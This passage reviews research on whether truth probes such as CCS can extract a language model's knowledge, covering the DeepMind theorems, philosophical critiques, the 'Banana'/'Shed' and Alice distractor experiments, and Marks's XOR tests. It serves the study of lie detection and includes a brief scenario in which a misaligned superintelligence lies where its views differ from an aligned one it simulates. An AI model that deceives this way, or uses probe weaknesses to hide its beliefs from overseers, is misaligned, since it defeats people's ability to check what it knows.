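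The paper's argument for hidden knowledge rested partly on CCS being more accurate than the model's own answers. Its figures suggest caution about drawing that conclusion from such gaps. Calibration raised the average accuracy of zero-shot answers by 4.4 points, from 62.8% to 67.2%, and CCS was 4.0 points more accurate than the calibrated answers. Nobody would describe the gain from calibration as uncovering hidden knowledge.

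In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) studied why probes and outputs disagree about whether statements are true. They named three kinds of disagreement. In confabulation, the output is confident while the probe is uncertain. In deception, both are confident but favour different answers. In heterogeneity, the probe is better on some groups of questions and the output on others, and combining them can improve accuracy.

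Only deception resembles a case where a model represents the truth but states something else. Liu, Casper and colleagues found that in many cases probes did better because they were better calibrated on uncertain questions, meaning that their probabilities more closely matched how often they were right, and not because a larger share of their answers were both confident and correct. A probe can gain a few points of average accuracy by getting more borderline questions right, even if it never confidently contradicts a false answer that the model gives confidently.

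## Proofs and arguments about what consistency and labels can identify

Rerunning CCS could not show whether an accurate probe detects truth, human opinion or the model's own belief, because the three agree on nearly every question in the datasets. Other critics asked what a probe's training could single out, even in principle. A group at Google DeepMind proved two theorems about the CCS loss, and two philosophers, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, made more general arguments that also apply to probes trained with labels.

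### Any yes/no feature can reach zero loss

Farquhar, Varma, Kenton and colleagues published the theorems in December 2023 in *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. According to the first theorem, for every yes/no feature of the questions, there is a probe that achieves the lowest possible CCS loss and outputs that feature as its answer. The feature can be anything with a definite value for each question, such as whether the question starts with "Is".

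Let h be 1 if a question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Define a probe that outputs h for the "Yes" half of the contrast pair and 1 − h for the "No" half. The proof consists of putting these outputs into the loss:

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence loss = [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0

The second line holds because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. Neither loss can be negative, so a total of zero is optimal. CCS averages two estimates, p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Both equal h here, so the answer is "Yes" exactly when the question has the feature.

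Four questions are enough to see the effect:

| Question | Correct answer | Starts with "Is" (h) | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Is Paris in Spain? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is ice frozen water? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Do fish have feathers? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

This probe gets two answers out of four right, and it still gets two right if the sign choice is reversed. There are 16 ways to answer four questions with "Yes" or "No", and a probe for any of them, including the truthful one, has zero loss. Real probes can't output exactly 0 or 1, because the sigmoid function only approaches these values, but they can come very close. Outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 give a loss of 0.0001.

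### Changing the answers without changing the loss

The first theorem is about perfect probes, and trained probes always have some loss. The second theorem shows that, among imperfect probes, a lower loss does not point towards truth. For any probe and any classification of the questions, however arbitrary, there is another probe that has the same loss and gives the answers in that classification. It keeps the original probe's two outputs for each question where the answer already matches the classification, and replaces each output p with 1 − p where it doesn't.

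The consistency loss stays the same because it is the square of p⁺ + p⁻ − 1. After the replacement, this quantity becomes

(1 − p⁺) + (1 − p⁻) − 1 = −(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)

and squaring removes the minus sign.

The original confidence loss does change. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 have a confidence loss of 0.2² = 0.04, but after the replacement they are 0.1 and 0.8, with a confidence loss of 0.1² = 0.01. The original formula rewards outputs near 0 and ignores outputs near 1, which is also why the best constant probe outputs 0.4 and not 0.5. The DeepMind researchers saw no reason to want this bias, so they used a symmetrised version, both for the theorem and in all their experiments:

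symmetrised confidence loss = [min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)]²

The four numbers in the brackets are the same before and after the replacement, only in a different order, so their minimum is the same too. In the example it is 0.1 both times, and the total loss is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Meanwhile the combined estimate moves from 0.85 to 0.15, which changes the answer from "Yes" to "No". (An estimate of exactly 0.5 would stay at 0.5, a borderline case that the published proof ignores.)

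Whatever loss a probe reaches, then, another probe can reach the same loss with any other set of answers, so a low loss alone is no evidence that the answers are true. This matters for how people use CCS, because Burns and colleagues trained the probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss.

### Which of these probes can CCS find?

The theorems prove that such probes exist as mathematical functions. The DeepMind researchers conceded that a linear probe may be unable to express these functions, and that training may not find them even if the probe can express them. They concluded that any success of CCS must come from inductive biases, meaning whatever makes training favour one solution over another, such as the prompt, the optimisation algorithm or the choice of model. They compared the result to that of Locatello and colleagues (2019), who found that unsupervised learning seemingly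 cannot identify the separate factors behind a dataset.

The concession is larger than it may look. CCS uses the same weights for both halves of a pair, so a probe for "starts with 'Is'" has to give a high output for one half and a low output for the other, depending on whether the question starts with "Is". Let e be +1 for a text ending in "Yes" and −1 for one ending in "No", and let f be +1 if the question starts with "Is" and −1 if it doesn't. The probe's output must be high when e and f are equal and low when they differ.

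Suppose the activation contains only these two numbers. A linear probe computes a·e + c·f + b, which must be positive for (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Adding these gives 2b > 0. It must also be negative for (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and adding those gives 2b < 0, so no linear probe can satisfy both conditions. But if the model also computes the product e·f as a third number, a weight on that number alone is enough. Normalisation removes e but leaves e·f unchanged as long as half of the questions have the feature, because the product then averages zero over the "Yes" texts and over the "No" texts.

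Truth has the same structure. If f is +1 when the correct answer is "Yes", then a text is true exactly when e·f = 1. A model has a reason to compute this product, because knowing whether a text is true helps predict what follows. It is less clear why a model would combine the answer with the first word of the question. In a discussion of the paper, one of its authors guessed, calling it speculation, that models may often compute such products because the products let a weighted sum read off any yes/no function of two features. A reader who had plotted the activations of many true/false datasets had never noticed the pattern and would have been shocked if it held in general. Still, in the DeepMind experiments, linear CCS probes did learn some distractors, so the problem also arises for functions that a linear probe can express.

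Requiring a probe to be linear also does little to restrict its answers on the training questions. Burns and colleagues usually trained on 600 contrast pairs, or 1,200 texts. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, as in Llama 2-7b, a linear probe has more weights than there are texts to fit, and can usually produce almost any pattern of answers on them. But an arbitrary pattern would not carry over to new questions unless the activations encode a corresponding feature. The serious alternatives to truth are therefore features that the model itself represents, and the theorems don't show how many there are. The DeepMind researchers thought the burden of proof lay with those who expected linear probes to find knowledge, because nobody had given a theoretical reason why they would find it and not many other things.

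### Can coherence isolate truth?

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, had already argued that logical coherence cannot isolate truth. Their measurements on negated sentences prompted the argument, but it doesn't depend on them. Take a sentence x and a property P that sentences can have, such as being commonly believed. For any probability function Pr,

Pr(x ∧ P(x)) + Pr(¬x ∨ ¬P(x)) = 1

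where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The first term is the probability that x is true and commonly believed. The second is the probability that x is false or not commonly believed. These are opposites, so their probabilities must sum to 1. Levinstein and Herrmann inferred that a probe could satisfy coherence while tracking "true and commonly believed" instead of truth.

The equation is correct, but it doesn't describe what CCS checks. CCS applies one function to a sentence and then the same function to its negation. If the function is "true and commonly believed", the second term should be the probability that the negation is true and commonly believed, Pr(¬x ∧ P(¬x)). The two terms then need not sum to 1. Consider the question "Are bats blind?", to which the correct answer is "No", and suppose that most people would say "Yes":

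| Feature | "Yes" half | "No" half | CCS loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Commonly believed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| True and commonly believed | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| True or commonly believed | 1 | 1 | 2 |

CCS penalises the two mixed features here but not "commonly believed", which looks exactly as consistent as truth. The symmetrised loss would give the last mixed feature 1 instead of 2.

A yes/no feature passes the test if exactly one half of every pair has it. Many of the properties that worried Levinstein and Herrmann fail. "True and written in the style of Wikipedia" fails on any pair not written in that style, because neither half has the property. "Accepted by the scientific community" fails on open questions for the same reason. "Believed by person X" passes if X has a consistent opinion on every question. "Contains no negation" also passes when each pair is a sentence and its negation.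 Normalisation is supposed to remove this feature, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that it did not always work.

A feature that fails the test may still receive only a small penalty. If 5% of the questions concern popular misconceptions and people are right about the rest, "true and commonly believed" has an average loss of 0.05, a quarter of the constant probe's 0.20. The consistency penalty for this feature depends on the share of questions in the dataset on which it differs from truth.

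Adding more rules of probability would exclude more features, as Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledged. Majority opinion, for example, can be incoherent. Suppose one person believes both A and B, a second believes only A, and a third believes only B. Two out of three believe A and two out of three believe B, but only one believes "A and B". A test on conjunctions could therefore reject "believed by most people", but not the beliefs of a single coherent person, which satisfy every rule of probability even when they are wrong. Their argument therefore holds in a narrower form than they gave it. Coherence can eliminate many artificial mixtures, but it cannot separate the truth from a coherent point of view.

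A model's own beliefs might also fail a stricter consistency test. The DeepMind researchers pointed out that even approximate probabilistic reasoning over many propositions takes a great deal of computation, and suspected that a dangerous superintelligence would be easier to build than one with a mostly coherent model of the world. CCS only looks for consistency between a sentence and its negation, which is a far weaker requirement, so this is more of a problem for proposed extensions of CCS than for CCS itself.

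### What labels can teach

Levinstein and Herrmann argued that a probe trained on labelled sentences learns to predict the labels, which match the truth only if people have labelled the sentences correctly. Researchers therefore choose sentences they can label with confidence and leave out ones like "France is hexagonal", "We are morally responsible for our choices" or a claim about how a $15 minimum wage would affect unemployment.

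Many properties coincide with truth on the uncontroversial sentences that remain. Levinstein and Herrmann listed eleven that a probe might have learned instead, including "true and can be easily verified online", "true and socially acceptable to assert", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "true or believed by most Westerners". A probe that had learned any of these would have scored well on Azaria and Mitchell's datasets. Labelling errors could even favour the wrong property. For example, the dataset of scientific facts includes the sentence that humans have five senses, which textbooks often state but which is not clearly true.

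They compared this to a well-known failure of image classifiers. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier may learn to recognise the ground, and then mistake a cow on a beach for a camel. Adding photographs of cows on beaches can fix that, but adding examples can fix only part of the problem with truth. Negated sentences rule out the possibility that a probe has learned "true and contains no negation", and misconceptions that experts have corrected separate truth from popular belief. But no set of labels can separate truth from what the labellers believe, because the labels record those beliefs. This matters most on questions that the labellers can't answer, which are the ones people would most like to use a probe for.

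Lie detection poses a further difficulty because even perfect labels would record what is true, which may differ from what the model takes to be true. *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* notes that no well-defined procedure currently exists for labelling what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think the model knows.

The label argument shows only that a probe could learn the wrong property. Supervised learning always has this weakness but often works anyway. One reader of Burns's forum post thought the more important question was how simply the model represents truth. If truth is a single direction and the other properties a probe could learn require complicated calculations, a linear probe will probably find truth, with or without labels. Levinstein and Herrmann later accepted something similar. In a note to the 2024 philosophy journal version of their paper,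 *Still no lie detector for language models*, they say that probes might naturally find truth if the model represents it especially clearly, and call this a highly empirical question.

### Accurate probabilities and the model's beliefs

Levinstein and Herrmann argued against reading a probe's 0-to-1 outputs as the model's credences, or how confident it is in each statement. They gave a separate reason for each method.

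The confidence loss in CCS pushes every output towards an extreme. A probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 has a consistency loss of zero but a confidence loss of 0.16. Moving to 0.99 and 0.01 reduces the total loss to 0.0001, however unsure the model may be. At best, such a probe shows which of two answers the model favours. A loss that rewards honest probabilities has to compare them with whether each statement is true, which requires labels. For example, suppose that statements of a certain kind are true 60% of the time, and the penalty for an output r is (1 − r)² when the statement is true and r² when it is false. The average penalty is 0.6(1 − r)² + 0.4r², which is smallest at r = 0.6.

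A supervised probe can therefore learn accurate probabilities that may not be the model's. Levinstein and Herrmann imagined someone who earns money by forecasting share prices and whose only source is an uncle who is always wrong. The forecaster does well by predicting the opposite of whatever the uncle says, so the forecasts rely entirely on the uncle but contradict what he believes. Similarly, training rewards the probe for extracting accurate probabilities from the activations, whether or not those are the model's own probabilities.

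The same could happen with CCS when researchers use accuracy to choose the sign. If a direction recorded the views of someone who is always wrong, they would reverse it and report a very accurate truth probe. That probe would be fine for someone who only wants correct answers but useless for catching lies, because a lie contradicts the speaker's beliefs, and the probe would have those beliefs backwards.

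To say what is missing, Levinstein and Herrmann borrowed three conditions from Harding (2023), who proposed them for deciding when a pattern of activations represents a property:

- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the pattern could, in principle, misrepresent the property.

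The reversed forecasts satisfy the first condition but not the second, because the uncle buys shares according to his own predictions. High probe accuracy is likewise evidence only for the first. To test the second, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's answers change accordingly.

Philosophers disagree about the third condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects it, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains behaviour by itself, and so a test for representation need not include the condition. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein called it redundant for their purposes, but kept accuracy and use among their own standards. They also acknowledged that use is hard to establish for a language model, because nobody knows the overall algorithm it follows. The dispute makes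 little difference to truth probes, because use is the condition they are weakest on.

All this assumes that a language model can have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann rejected the argument, made by some researchers, that a model can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next token. An investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies to make a profit. Similarly, a model may need to keep track of what is true to predict text. They considered it largely an empirical question whether any particular model does so.

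### A few points of view or many

If coherent points of view are the main alternatives to truth, it matters how many of them a model represents. Burns's hope of picking out a model's own beliefs depended on this number being small.

The DeepMind researchers disagreed. They argued that representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitious people and many celebrities helps a model predict text from the internet. Models can also store more features than their activations have dimensions, by using overlapping directions. Each of these sets of beliefs would be about as consistent as the model's own, so extra consistency tests would not rule them out.

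These believers would not have to be human either. Burns proposed a test using questions that no human can answer, but it fails if the model also simulates a superhuman agent. The DeepMind researchers gave the example of a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with those of its developers) that contains a good model of an aligned superintelligence. It might even simulate a copy of itself that is wrong about exactly one point, because imagining being wrong is a useful way to reason.

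Burns had considered part of this problem. Suppose researchers have found one feature for what the model believes and another for what it thinks a misaligned system would say, but don't know which is which. The misaligned system lies wherever the two disagree. If it has to plan its lies, they should be easier to predict from its own representations than from the honest ones, which would identify it. Burns offered this only as a rough sketch. It would not help with the slightly mistaken copy, because that copy isn't lying.

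Part of the disagreement is about which features to count. Burns's claim was about features that a model represents consistently on ordinary questions, not everything it could represent if prompted. A list of beliefs that would be useful to simulate doesn't show that a model computes all of them while it reads "Are cats mammals?". The DeepMind researchers themselves suspected that some features appear only with particular prompts. If so, fewer features would compete with the model's own knowledge on any one prompt, but that knowledge might also be missing on some prompts.

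Commenters on Burns's post had a related argument about how many consistent probes a model might allow. Suppose that a model stores the truth of statements about ten topics in ten separate directions. A probe can combine them with a plus or minus sign for each topic, and all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations are perfectly consistent under negation, including one that is right about everything except medicine as well as the one that is right about everything. One commenter thought that real models might allow 2 to the power of several hundred such combinations. Another objected that a model cannot contain more features than its number of parameters allows. Both can be right, since a probe can form combinations that the model never computes. For example, a probe could give the answers of a person who is wrong only about medicine even if the model never simulates such a person.

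The evidence that models simulate many believers was weak. The DeepMind researchers had conceptual reasons for doubting the few-features hypothesis but admitted they had no solid empirical evidence against it. They had tried to show that CCS could find the beliefs of others, using statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, but the resulting probes were inconsistent and inaccurate. Possible explanations included a bug in their code, a model too weak to notice the pattern, and their hypothesis being wrong. Most of the researchers still gave their hypothesis a probability of 90 to 95%, and one gave it 75%.

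### The DeepMind authors' odds

When the paper came out, five of its six authors gave their views on CCS as a whole. They had hoped to build a deception detector that compared the knowledge CCS extracted with the model's statements, but gave up after spending a lot of time trying to make the method work. They estimated a probability of more than 95% that CCS would not directly help to implement any alignment strategy. For unsupervised consistency-based methods in general, their estimate was 70%, though they were less sure of this. Both numbers are judgements. The theorems support the first more than the second, because they cover only the CCS loss, and a different loss might use a property that the model's knowledge doesn't share with arbitrary features.

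They named three results that would substantially change their minds:

1. A demonstration, from the inner workings of a model, that it encodes its own knowledge differently from the knowledge of agents it simulates.
2. An unsupervised loss whose logical structure gives a strong reason to expect it to find the model's own knowledge.
3. An objective way to tell whether the model's own knowledge is among the features that a method has found.

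The DeepMind researchers considered the first moderately plausible, but had tried and failed to turn it into a property that a probe could search for. The third is closest to what they disputed with Burns and colleagues. They thought the CCS paper gave no evidence that the model's own knowledge was among the features it found, because a probe that found the beliefs of a simulated person who usually agrees with the human labels would score just as well. Burns had conceded much of this for existing models. He and the DeepMind researchers differed mainly on whether a future model's beliefs would be easy to pick out.

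## Experiments that plant a distracting feature

The theorems about the CCS loss prove that probes for arbitrary features exist, but not that training ever finds them. The DeepMind researchers therefore also ran experiments. They inserted a feature into the texts that was unrelated to the correct answer, trained probes as usual, and checked whether the probes sorted the questions by the correct answer or by that feature.

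### Models, methods and scoring

*Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* covers three models: T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also used; T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B further trained to follow instructions; and Chinchilla-70B, a much larger model that, like current chatbots, generates text from left to right. The researchers took the encoder's output from the two T5 models and layer 30 of 80 from Chinchilla, always at the last token of the text.

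Three datasets came from the CCS paper: IMDb (film reviews to classify as positive or negative), BoolQ (yes-no questions about a passage) and DBpedia (short texts to classify by topic). For each, the researchers compared a default prompt, similar to those in the CCS paper, with a modified prompt that differed only in its wording. They used one phrasing per dataset after finding that using several made no major difference.

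The DeepMind researchers tested three unsupervised methods: CCS, PCA on contrast pairs, and k-means, which sorts the differences between the two halves of each pair into two clusters. An untrained random probe served as the floor and a supervised linear probe as the ceiling. Anthropic later used the same kind of floor and ceiling to compare CCS and PCA with a probe trained on an easy labelled dataset. DeepMind's ceiling is generous because it is the supervised probe's accuracy on its own training examples.

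The researchers ran every method with 50 random seeds and reported all the runs, not only the one with the lowest loss. Their results therefore show how much the outcome depends on the random starting weights.

### "Banana" or "Shed"

In the default prompt for film reviews, the review is followed by "Between positive and negative, the sentiment of this example is", then "positive" in one prompt of the contrast pair and "negative" in the other. The modified prompt adds a full stop and one more word, which is the same in both prompts of a pair. This word is "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest.

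The researchers assigned the words at random, so the words carry no information about the reviews. A probe that sorts the reviews perfectly by the added word gets the sentiment right about half the time.

On Chinchilla with the default prompt, all three unsupervised methods (CCS, PCA and k-means) classified the sentiment accurately. Adding "Banana" or "Shed" to the reviews reduced their accuracy on sentiment to 50%, while PCA and k-means separated the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews with high accuracy. A substantial number of the 50 CCS probes separated the two words perfectly and the others did not, although the probes differed only in their starting weights.

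Chinchilla's activations still contained the sentiment. When the researchers plotted the three directions of greatest variance, the reviews formed two main groups, one for each word, and divided more weakly by sentiment. Supervised probes also worked well in all the experiments. The unsupervised methods therefore missed information that a linear probe could use, and the researchers concluded that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations.

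This conclusion almost follows from the definition of PCA, which finds the direction of greatest variance. It is more informative about CCS, whose loss was supposed to favour truth over other prominent features. But the set-up also gave the distractor an advantage, because the researchers read the activation at the last token, which in the modified prompt is part of the added word.

### Alice's stated opinion

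Ordinary datasets don't have "Banana" at the end of half their texts, so the next experiment used a more natural distractor. The modified prompt describes Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone agrees with and whose answers everyone always copies. Either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" follows the review, again at random. The question "What do you think?" comes next, and the text ends with "I think it is positive" in one half of the pair and "I think it is negative" in the other.

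On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but predicted the sentiment of the reviews poorly. The CCS probes no longer split into two groups. In the plot of the activations, the points divided mainly by Alice's opinion, with subgroups for the actual sentiment. Probes on Chinchilla's other layers had the same problem as those on layer 30.

It is tempting to conclude that CCS found the beliefs of a simulated character, which was what the DeepMind researchers expected to happen with more capable models. But a footnote in *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* offers a simpler explanation. The word "positive" or "negative" appears twice near the end of each text, once in Alice's opinion and once in the answer, and the probe may only register whether the two words match:

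| Alice's opinion | "Positive" half | "Negative" half | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | match (1) | no match (0) | positive |
| negative | no match (0) | match (1) | negative |

A probe that detects only the word used to state Alice's opinion has zero CCS loss and predicts her opinion perfectly, but it would respond the same way if the word came from a film title. The researchers wrote that their results fit equally well whether the probe tracks Alice's opinion or only the word. A prompt that gave her opinion in other words, such as "Alice loved it", would help show which one it tracks.

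Another weakness of the prompt is that its last sentence is about what the speaker thinks, and the earlier text states that everyone copies Alice's answers. If Alice thinks the review is positive, "I think it is positive" is probably true of this speaker even if the review is negative. A probe that tracked the truth of that sentence would also match Alice's opinion, and the experiment would count it as distracted.

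### Alice's bias against companies

The third experiment removed the repeated word by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. It used texts from DBpedia, each belonging to one of 14 categories, such as company, animal or film. The prompt offers the correct category and a wrong one as two numbered choices, and it begins with three worked examples in which Alice answers such questions. She gets all three right in the default version, but in the modified version she is an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "Company". There she correctly identifies an album but calls an audio company an animal and a drinks company an album, and the prompt explains why. The prompt then gives a fourth text to classify. One half of the pair ends with Alice saying "Choice 1" and the other with her saying "Choice 2".

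The researchers made half of the texts about companies and chose the probe's sign using only the other topics. A probe that follows Alice is right about everything except companies, so choosing the sign using all the texts could have reversed its answers and hidden the pattern.

With the default prompt, the probes were accurate on both kinds of text. With the modified prompt, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answers about companies, but CCS still did relatively well on the other topics, which rules out a general loss of accuracy. PCA and k-means mostly kept giving the correct topic, and neither divided the activations by Alice's answer. It is possible, as the researchers argued, that these methods could also fail, because the activations now formed four clusters, which a method could divide either by the correct choice or by Alice's answer.

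This is the best evidence that CCS can follow a character's point of view, because a probe can't predict Alice's answer just by matching one word with another. It has to use the topic of the text, or something closely related. In a talk on the work, also called *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, one of the researchers said these probes had learned the anti-capitalist feature instead of the truth feature.

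However, it is unclear which answer a truth probe should give here. The text to classify ends with the claim that Alice says "Choice 1" or "Choice 2", not with a claim about its topic, and this comes right after an explanation that she will again avoid saying "Company". So for a text about a company, the true half of the contrast pair is the one in which Alice picks the wrong category. The probes that followed her may have tracked whether the statement was literally true, and the others may have tracked the topic. Either way, the CCS loss did not determine which of these a probe learned, since probes trained on the same data from different starting weights differed in whether they followed Alice.

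### Three ways of asking the same question

The last of these experiments added no distractor. It used TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen because language models tend to answer them with common misconceptions. Each prompt paired a question with a true or false answer and asked whether the answer was true.

The researchers compared three versions of the prompt. The default version had no introduction. The "professor" version began with a passage about a Professor Smith, who is instructed to take each question literally and avoid common myths. TruthfulQA's creators had written this passage to make models answer better. The "literal" version kept the instructions but left out the professor, to check whether mentioning a character made the difference.

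On Chinchilla, the default prompt gave poor accuracy. Both longer prompts did better, especially with PCA and k-means, and the true and false answers formed somewhat clearer clusters in the activations. The researchers argued that a method that detects knowledge should not depend on the prompt's wording, because the wording does not change which answers are true.

A defender of CCS could blame the prompt rather than the probe, since the instructions may change what the model computes. Burns and colleagues wrote that CCS works only if the model evaluates whether a text is true while processing it. A model predicting the text of an ordinary internet quiz may not do this for a question about a popular myth, in which case no probe could recover the evaluation from its activations.

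This reply does not help someone who wants to use the method. Users need known answers to tell that the professor prompt is better, but unsupervised probes are mainly meant for questions without known answers. In their discussion of the work, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues concluded that "the default isn't safe". Avoiding unusual additions to the prompt doesn't ensure that the model's own knowledge is among the features a probe can find.

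### Weaker effects in other models

The results above all come from Chinchilla. They were less uniform on the other models, and on some of the other datasets:

| Experiment | Chinchilla-70B | T5-11B | T5-FLAN-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Banana" or "Shed" | Probes follow the word on IMDb and BoolQ, mixed on DBpedia | Probes follow the word on IMDb and BoolQ, near chance on DBpedia | More resistant, though some CCS probes follow the word |
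| Alice's stated opinion | One mention is enough | One mention is enough | The researchers used five mentions, and CCS results still varied |
| Alice's bias against companies | Almost half of the CCS probes follow her | Probes mostly separate companies from all other topics | Probes stay accurate |
| Wording on TruthfulQA | Default clearly worse | Mostly near chance | Few systematic differences |

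The mixed result for Chinchilla on DBpedia fits the researchers' explanation that unsupervised methods tend to find the most prominent feature. The correct choice was the direction of greatest variance and the added word came second, so PCA and k-means found the correct choice, while CCS sometimes found the correct choice and sometimes the added word. Prominence also accounts for the failure with T5-11B on the same dataset, where a supervised probe solved the task but every unsupervised method was close to guessing, presumably because the correct choice did not stand out enough.

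T5-FLAN-XXL is the most important exception because it was trained to follow instructions, as nearly all chatbots now are. A single mention of Alice's opinion had too little effect on this model to give a clear result, so the researchers mentioned it five times, in sentences such as "She says it's clearly positive". They suspected that the instruction training had made the model more robust. The repetition makes the result harder to interpret, because the probe now has five earlier words to match with the answer. The company experiment had no effect on this model's accuracy. The researchers thought that repetition might change this, but did not test it.

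One commenter on the post by Farquhar and colleagues doubted that Chinchilla could be a fair test. Its developers trained it only to predict human text, so on this view every belief it represents belongs to some simulated writer, and it has no knowledge of its own for a probe to miss. A model might have such knowledge only after further training had made it an assistant with a consistent character. If this is right, the clearest results, which come from Chinchilla, still show which features the methods find, but they are weaker evidence about whether the methods could find an assistant's beliefs.

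The failed experiment on political beliefs would have been closer to ordinary data than any of these, since it described no character and repeated no opinion. The causes already mentioned are only possibilities, but the researchers did find that the probes failed to carry over from the training statements to the statements used to interpret the probes. Without this experiment, the evidence that CCS finds another person's point of view depends mainly on the two Alice prompts.

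### How can CCS detect "Banana"?

In the comments on the same post, Sam Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, questioned the first experiment. Marks could not see how CCS would learn a probe that outputs 1 for every text ending in "Banana" and 0 for every text ending in "Shed". Both halves of a contrast pair end in the same added word, so p⁺ and p⁻ would always be equal for this probe. Its consistency loss would be 1 for every pair, five times the total loss of the constant probe. Its combined estimate would always be 0.5, so it could not separate the two groups of questions.

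Rohin Shah, one of the DeepMind authors, replied that CCS had learned something else. The exclusive-or (XOR) of two yes/no features is 1 when exactly one of them is present and 0 when both or neither are. In the BoolQ version of the experiment, each text ends in "True" or "False" followed by "Banana" or "Shed". The XOR of "True" and "Banana" has these values:

| | "Banana" | "Shed" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
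| "True" half | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "False" half | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

A probe that outputs these values gives 1 and 0 for the two halves of a "Shed" question, and 0 and 1 for the two halves of a "Banana" question. Its loss is zero on both kinds of question, and it labels every "Shed" question "True" and every "Banana" question "False".

Normalisation does not prevent this. The feature "contains the answer 'True'" has the value 1 throughout the first row and 0 throughout the second, so subtracting each row's average removes it. But the XOR averages 0.5 in both rows, so subtracting the average only shifts its values from 0 and 1 to −0.5 and 0.5.

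No weighted sum of "True" and "Banana" produces this table, so a linear probe can output the XOR only if the model represents it along a separate direction. Marks had never seen such a direction in his plots, but Shah said the DeepMind team had seen one in plots they had not put in the paper.

He also suggested why a model might compute it. The table has four cells. A weighted sum of "True", "Banana" and their XOR has three weights and a constant, which is enough to give each cell any value. With the XOR available, later layers can therefore read off any yes/no function of the two features. This should be especially useful when a question is followed by an answer, because the truth of the completed text is itself an XOR. An answer "False" is true exactly when an answer "True" would be wrong. For the same reason, it is hard to see how more normalisation could remove the distractor without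 also removing truth. (Later researchers tried other forms of normalisation.)

### Marks's own test

Marks found this so implausible that he set out to refute it, and published the results in January 2024. He used LLaMA-2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, and two datasets from *The Geometry of Truth*. One contains 1,500 statements about where cities are, and the other contains their negations, such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela". He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each text then had three yes/no features: whether it began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether the statement was true.

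He took the activations at layer 14 for the final full stop and trained supervised linear probes on 80% of the texts. On the other 20%, the probes were perfect or nearly perfect at classifying the XORs, including the XOR of "Alice" and "not", which he had chosen because a model has no obvious use for it. By contrast, the XOR of "not" and "true" indicates whether the statement would be true without the "not", information a model may well need.

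A probe can reach 75% accuracy on this task without an XOR direction if the four combinations are equally common. It only has to detect whether at least one of the words "Alice" and "not" is present, which gives the wrong answer only when both are. Near-perfect accuracy requires more than that. Marks also subtracted the averages of the negated and the other statements separately, as CCS would. Linear probes could then no longer detect "not", but they could still detect its XOR with "Alice". He got similar results with "Alice" or "Bob" at the end, and with "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed" after random text.

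Marks conceded that he had been wrong and Shah had been right. But Shah's claim was narrower than the one Marks had tested. Shah had said that the XOR existed in the setting his team studied, and he had guessed that models often compute XORs, but he had also said he did not expect them to do so for arbitrary features.

The general claim remains doubtful. One commenter tried a similar test on another model, using the names "Alice" and "Bob" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews as features. Probes for the individual features were more than 90% accurate, but the probe for their XOR reached at most 75% at any layer, which is no better than a probe that detects "or" would do. The result was preliminary and the commenter had little confidence in it, but it is a reason not to generalise from word-level features in short, uniform sentences about cities to every pair of features.

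The XORs might have arisen by chance. An activation in LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 numbers, and after many layers of computation some direction among them might happen to separate any two groups of texts. To test this, Marks shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices and repeated the experiment. Shuffling preserves the model's size and many of its statistical properties but removes what it learned in training. Linear probes on the shuffled model could still detect "Alice" and "not", but they did no better than the 75% baseline on their XOR. The XOR direction therefore depends on something the model learned.

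Some probes on the shuffled model scored well below 50%, which made readers suspicious. Marks traced this to the small dataset. If more than half of the training statements about India happen to be true, then more than half of those left for testing must be false, and a probe that has learned "India means true" will do worse than guessing. In his further check with 10,000 texts, no probe fell far below 50%.

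### Why XORs threaten transfer

The dispute started with CCS, but it affects every linear probe, including those trained with labels. Suppose researchers train a truth probe only on statements about geography and then use it on statements about medicine. Let a be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let b be −1 for geography and +1 for medicine. The product a·b then represents the XOR.

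Throughout the training data b is −1, so a·b is always equal to −a. Both features predict the labels perfectly, and nothing in the data favours one over the other. If they vary equally strongly in the activations, the probe will give them weights of equal size and opposite sign, and its score for a statement will be

a − a·b

The score is 2a for geography, which gives the right answer every time. For medicine, where b is +1, the score is a − a = 0, so the probe does no better than chance. This happens whenever the model represents some feature that was constant during training and changes afterwards, which is almost always the case. It does not require a spurious correlation between truth and geography.

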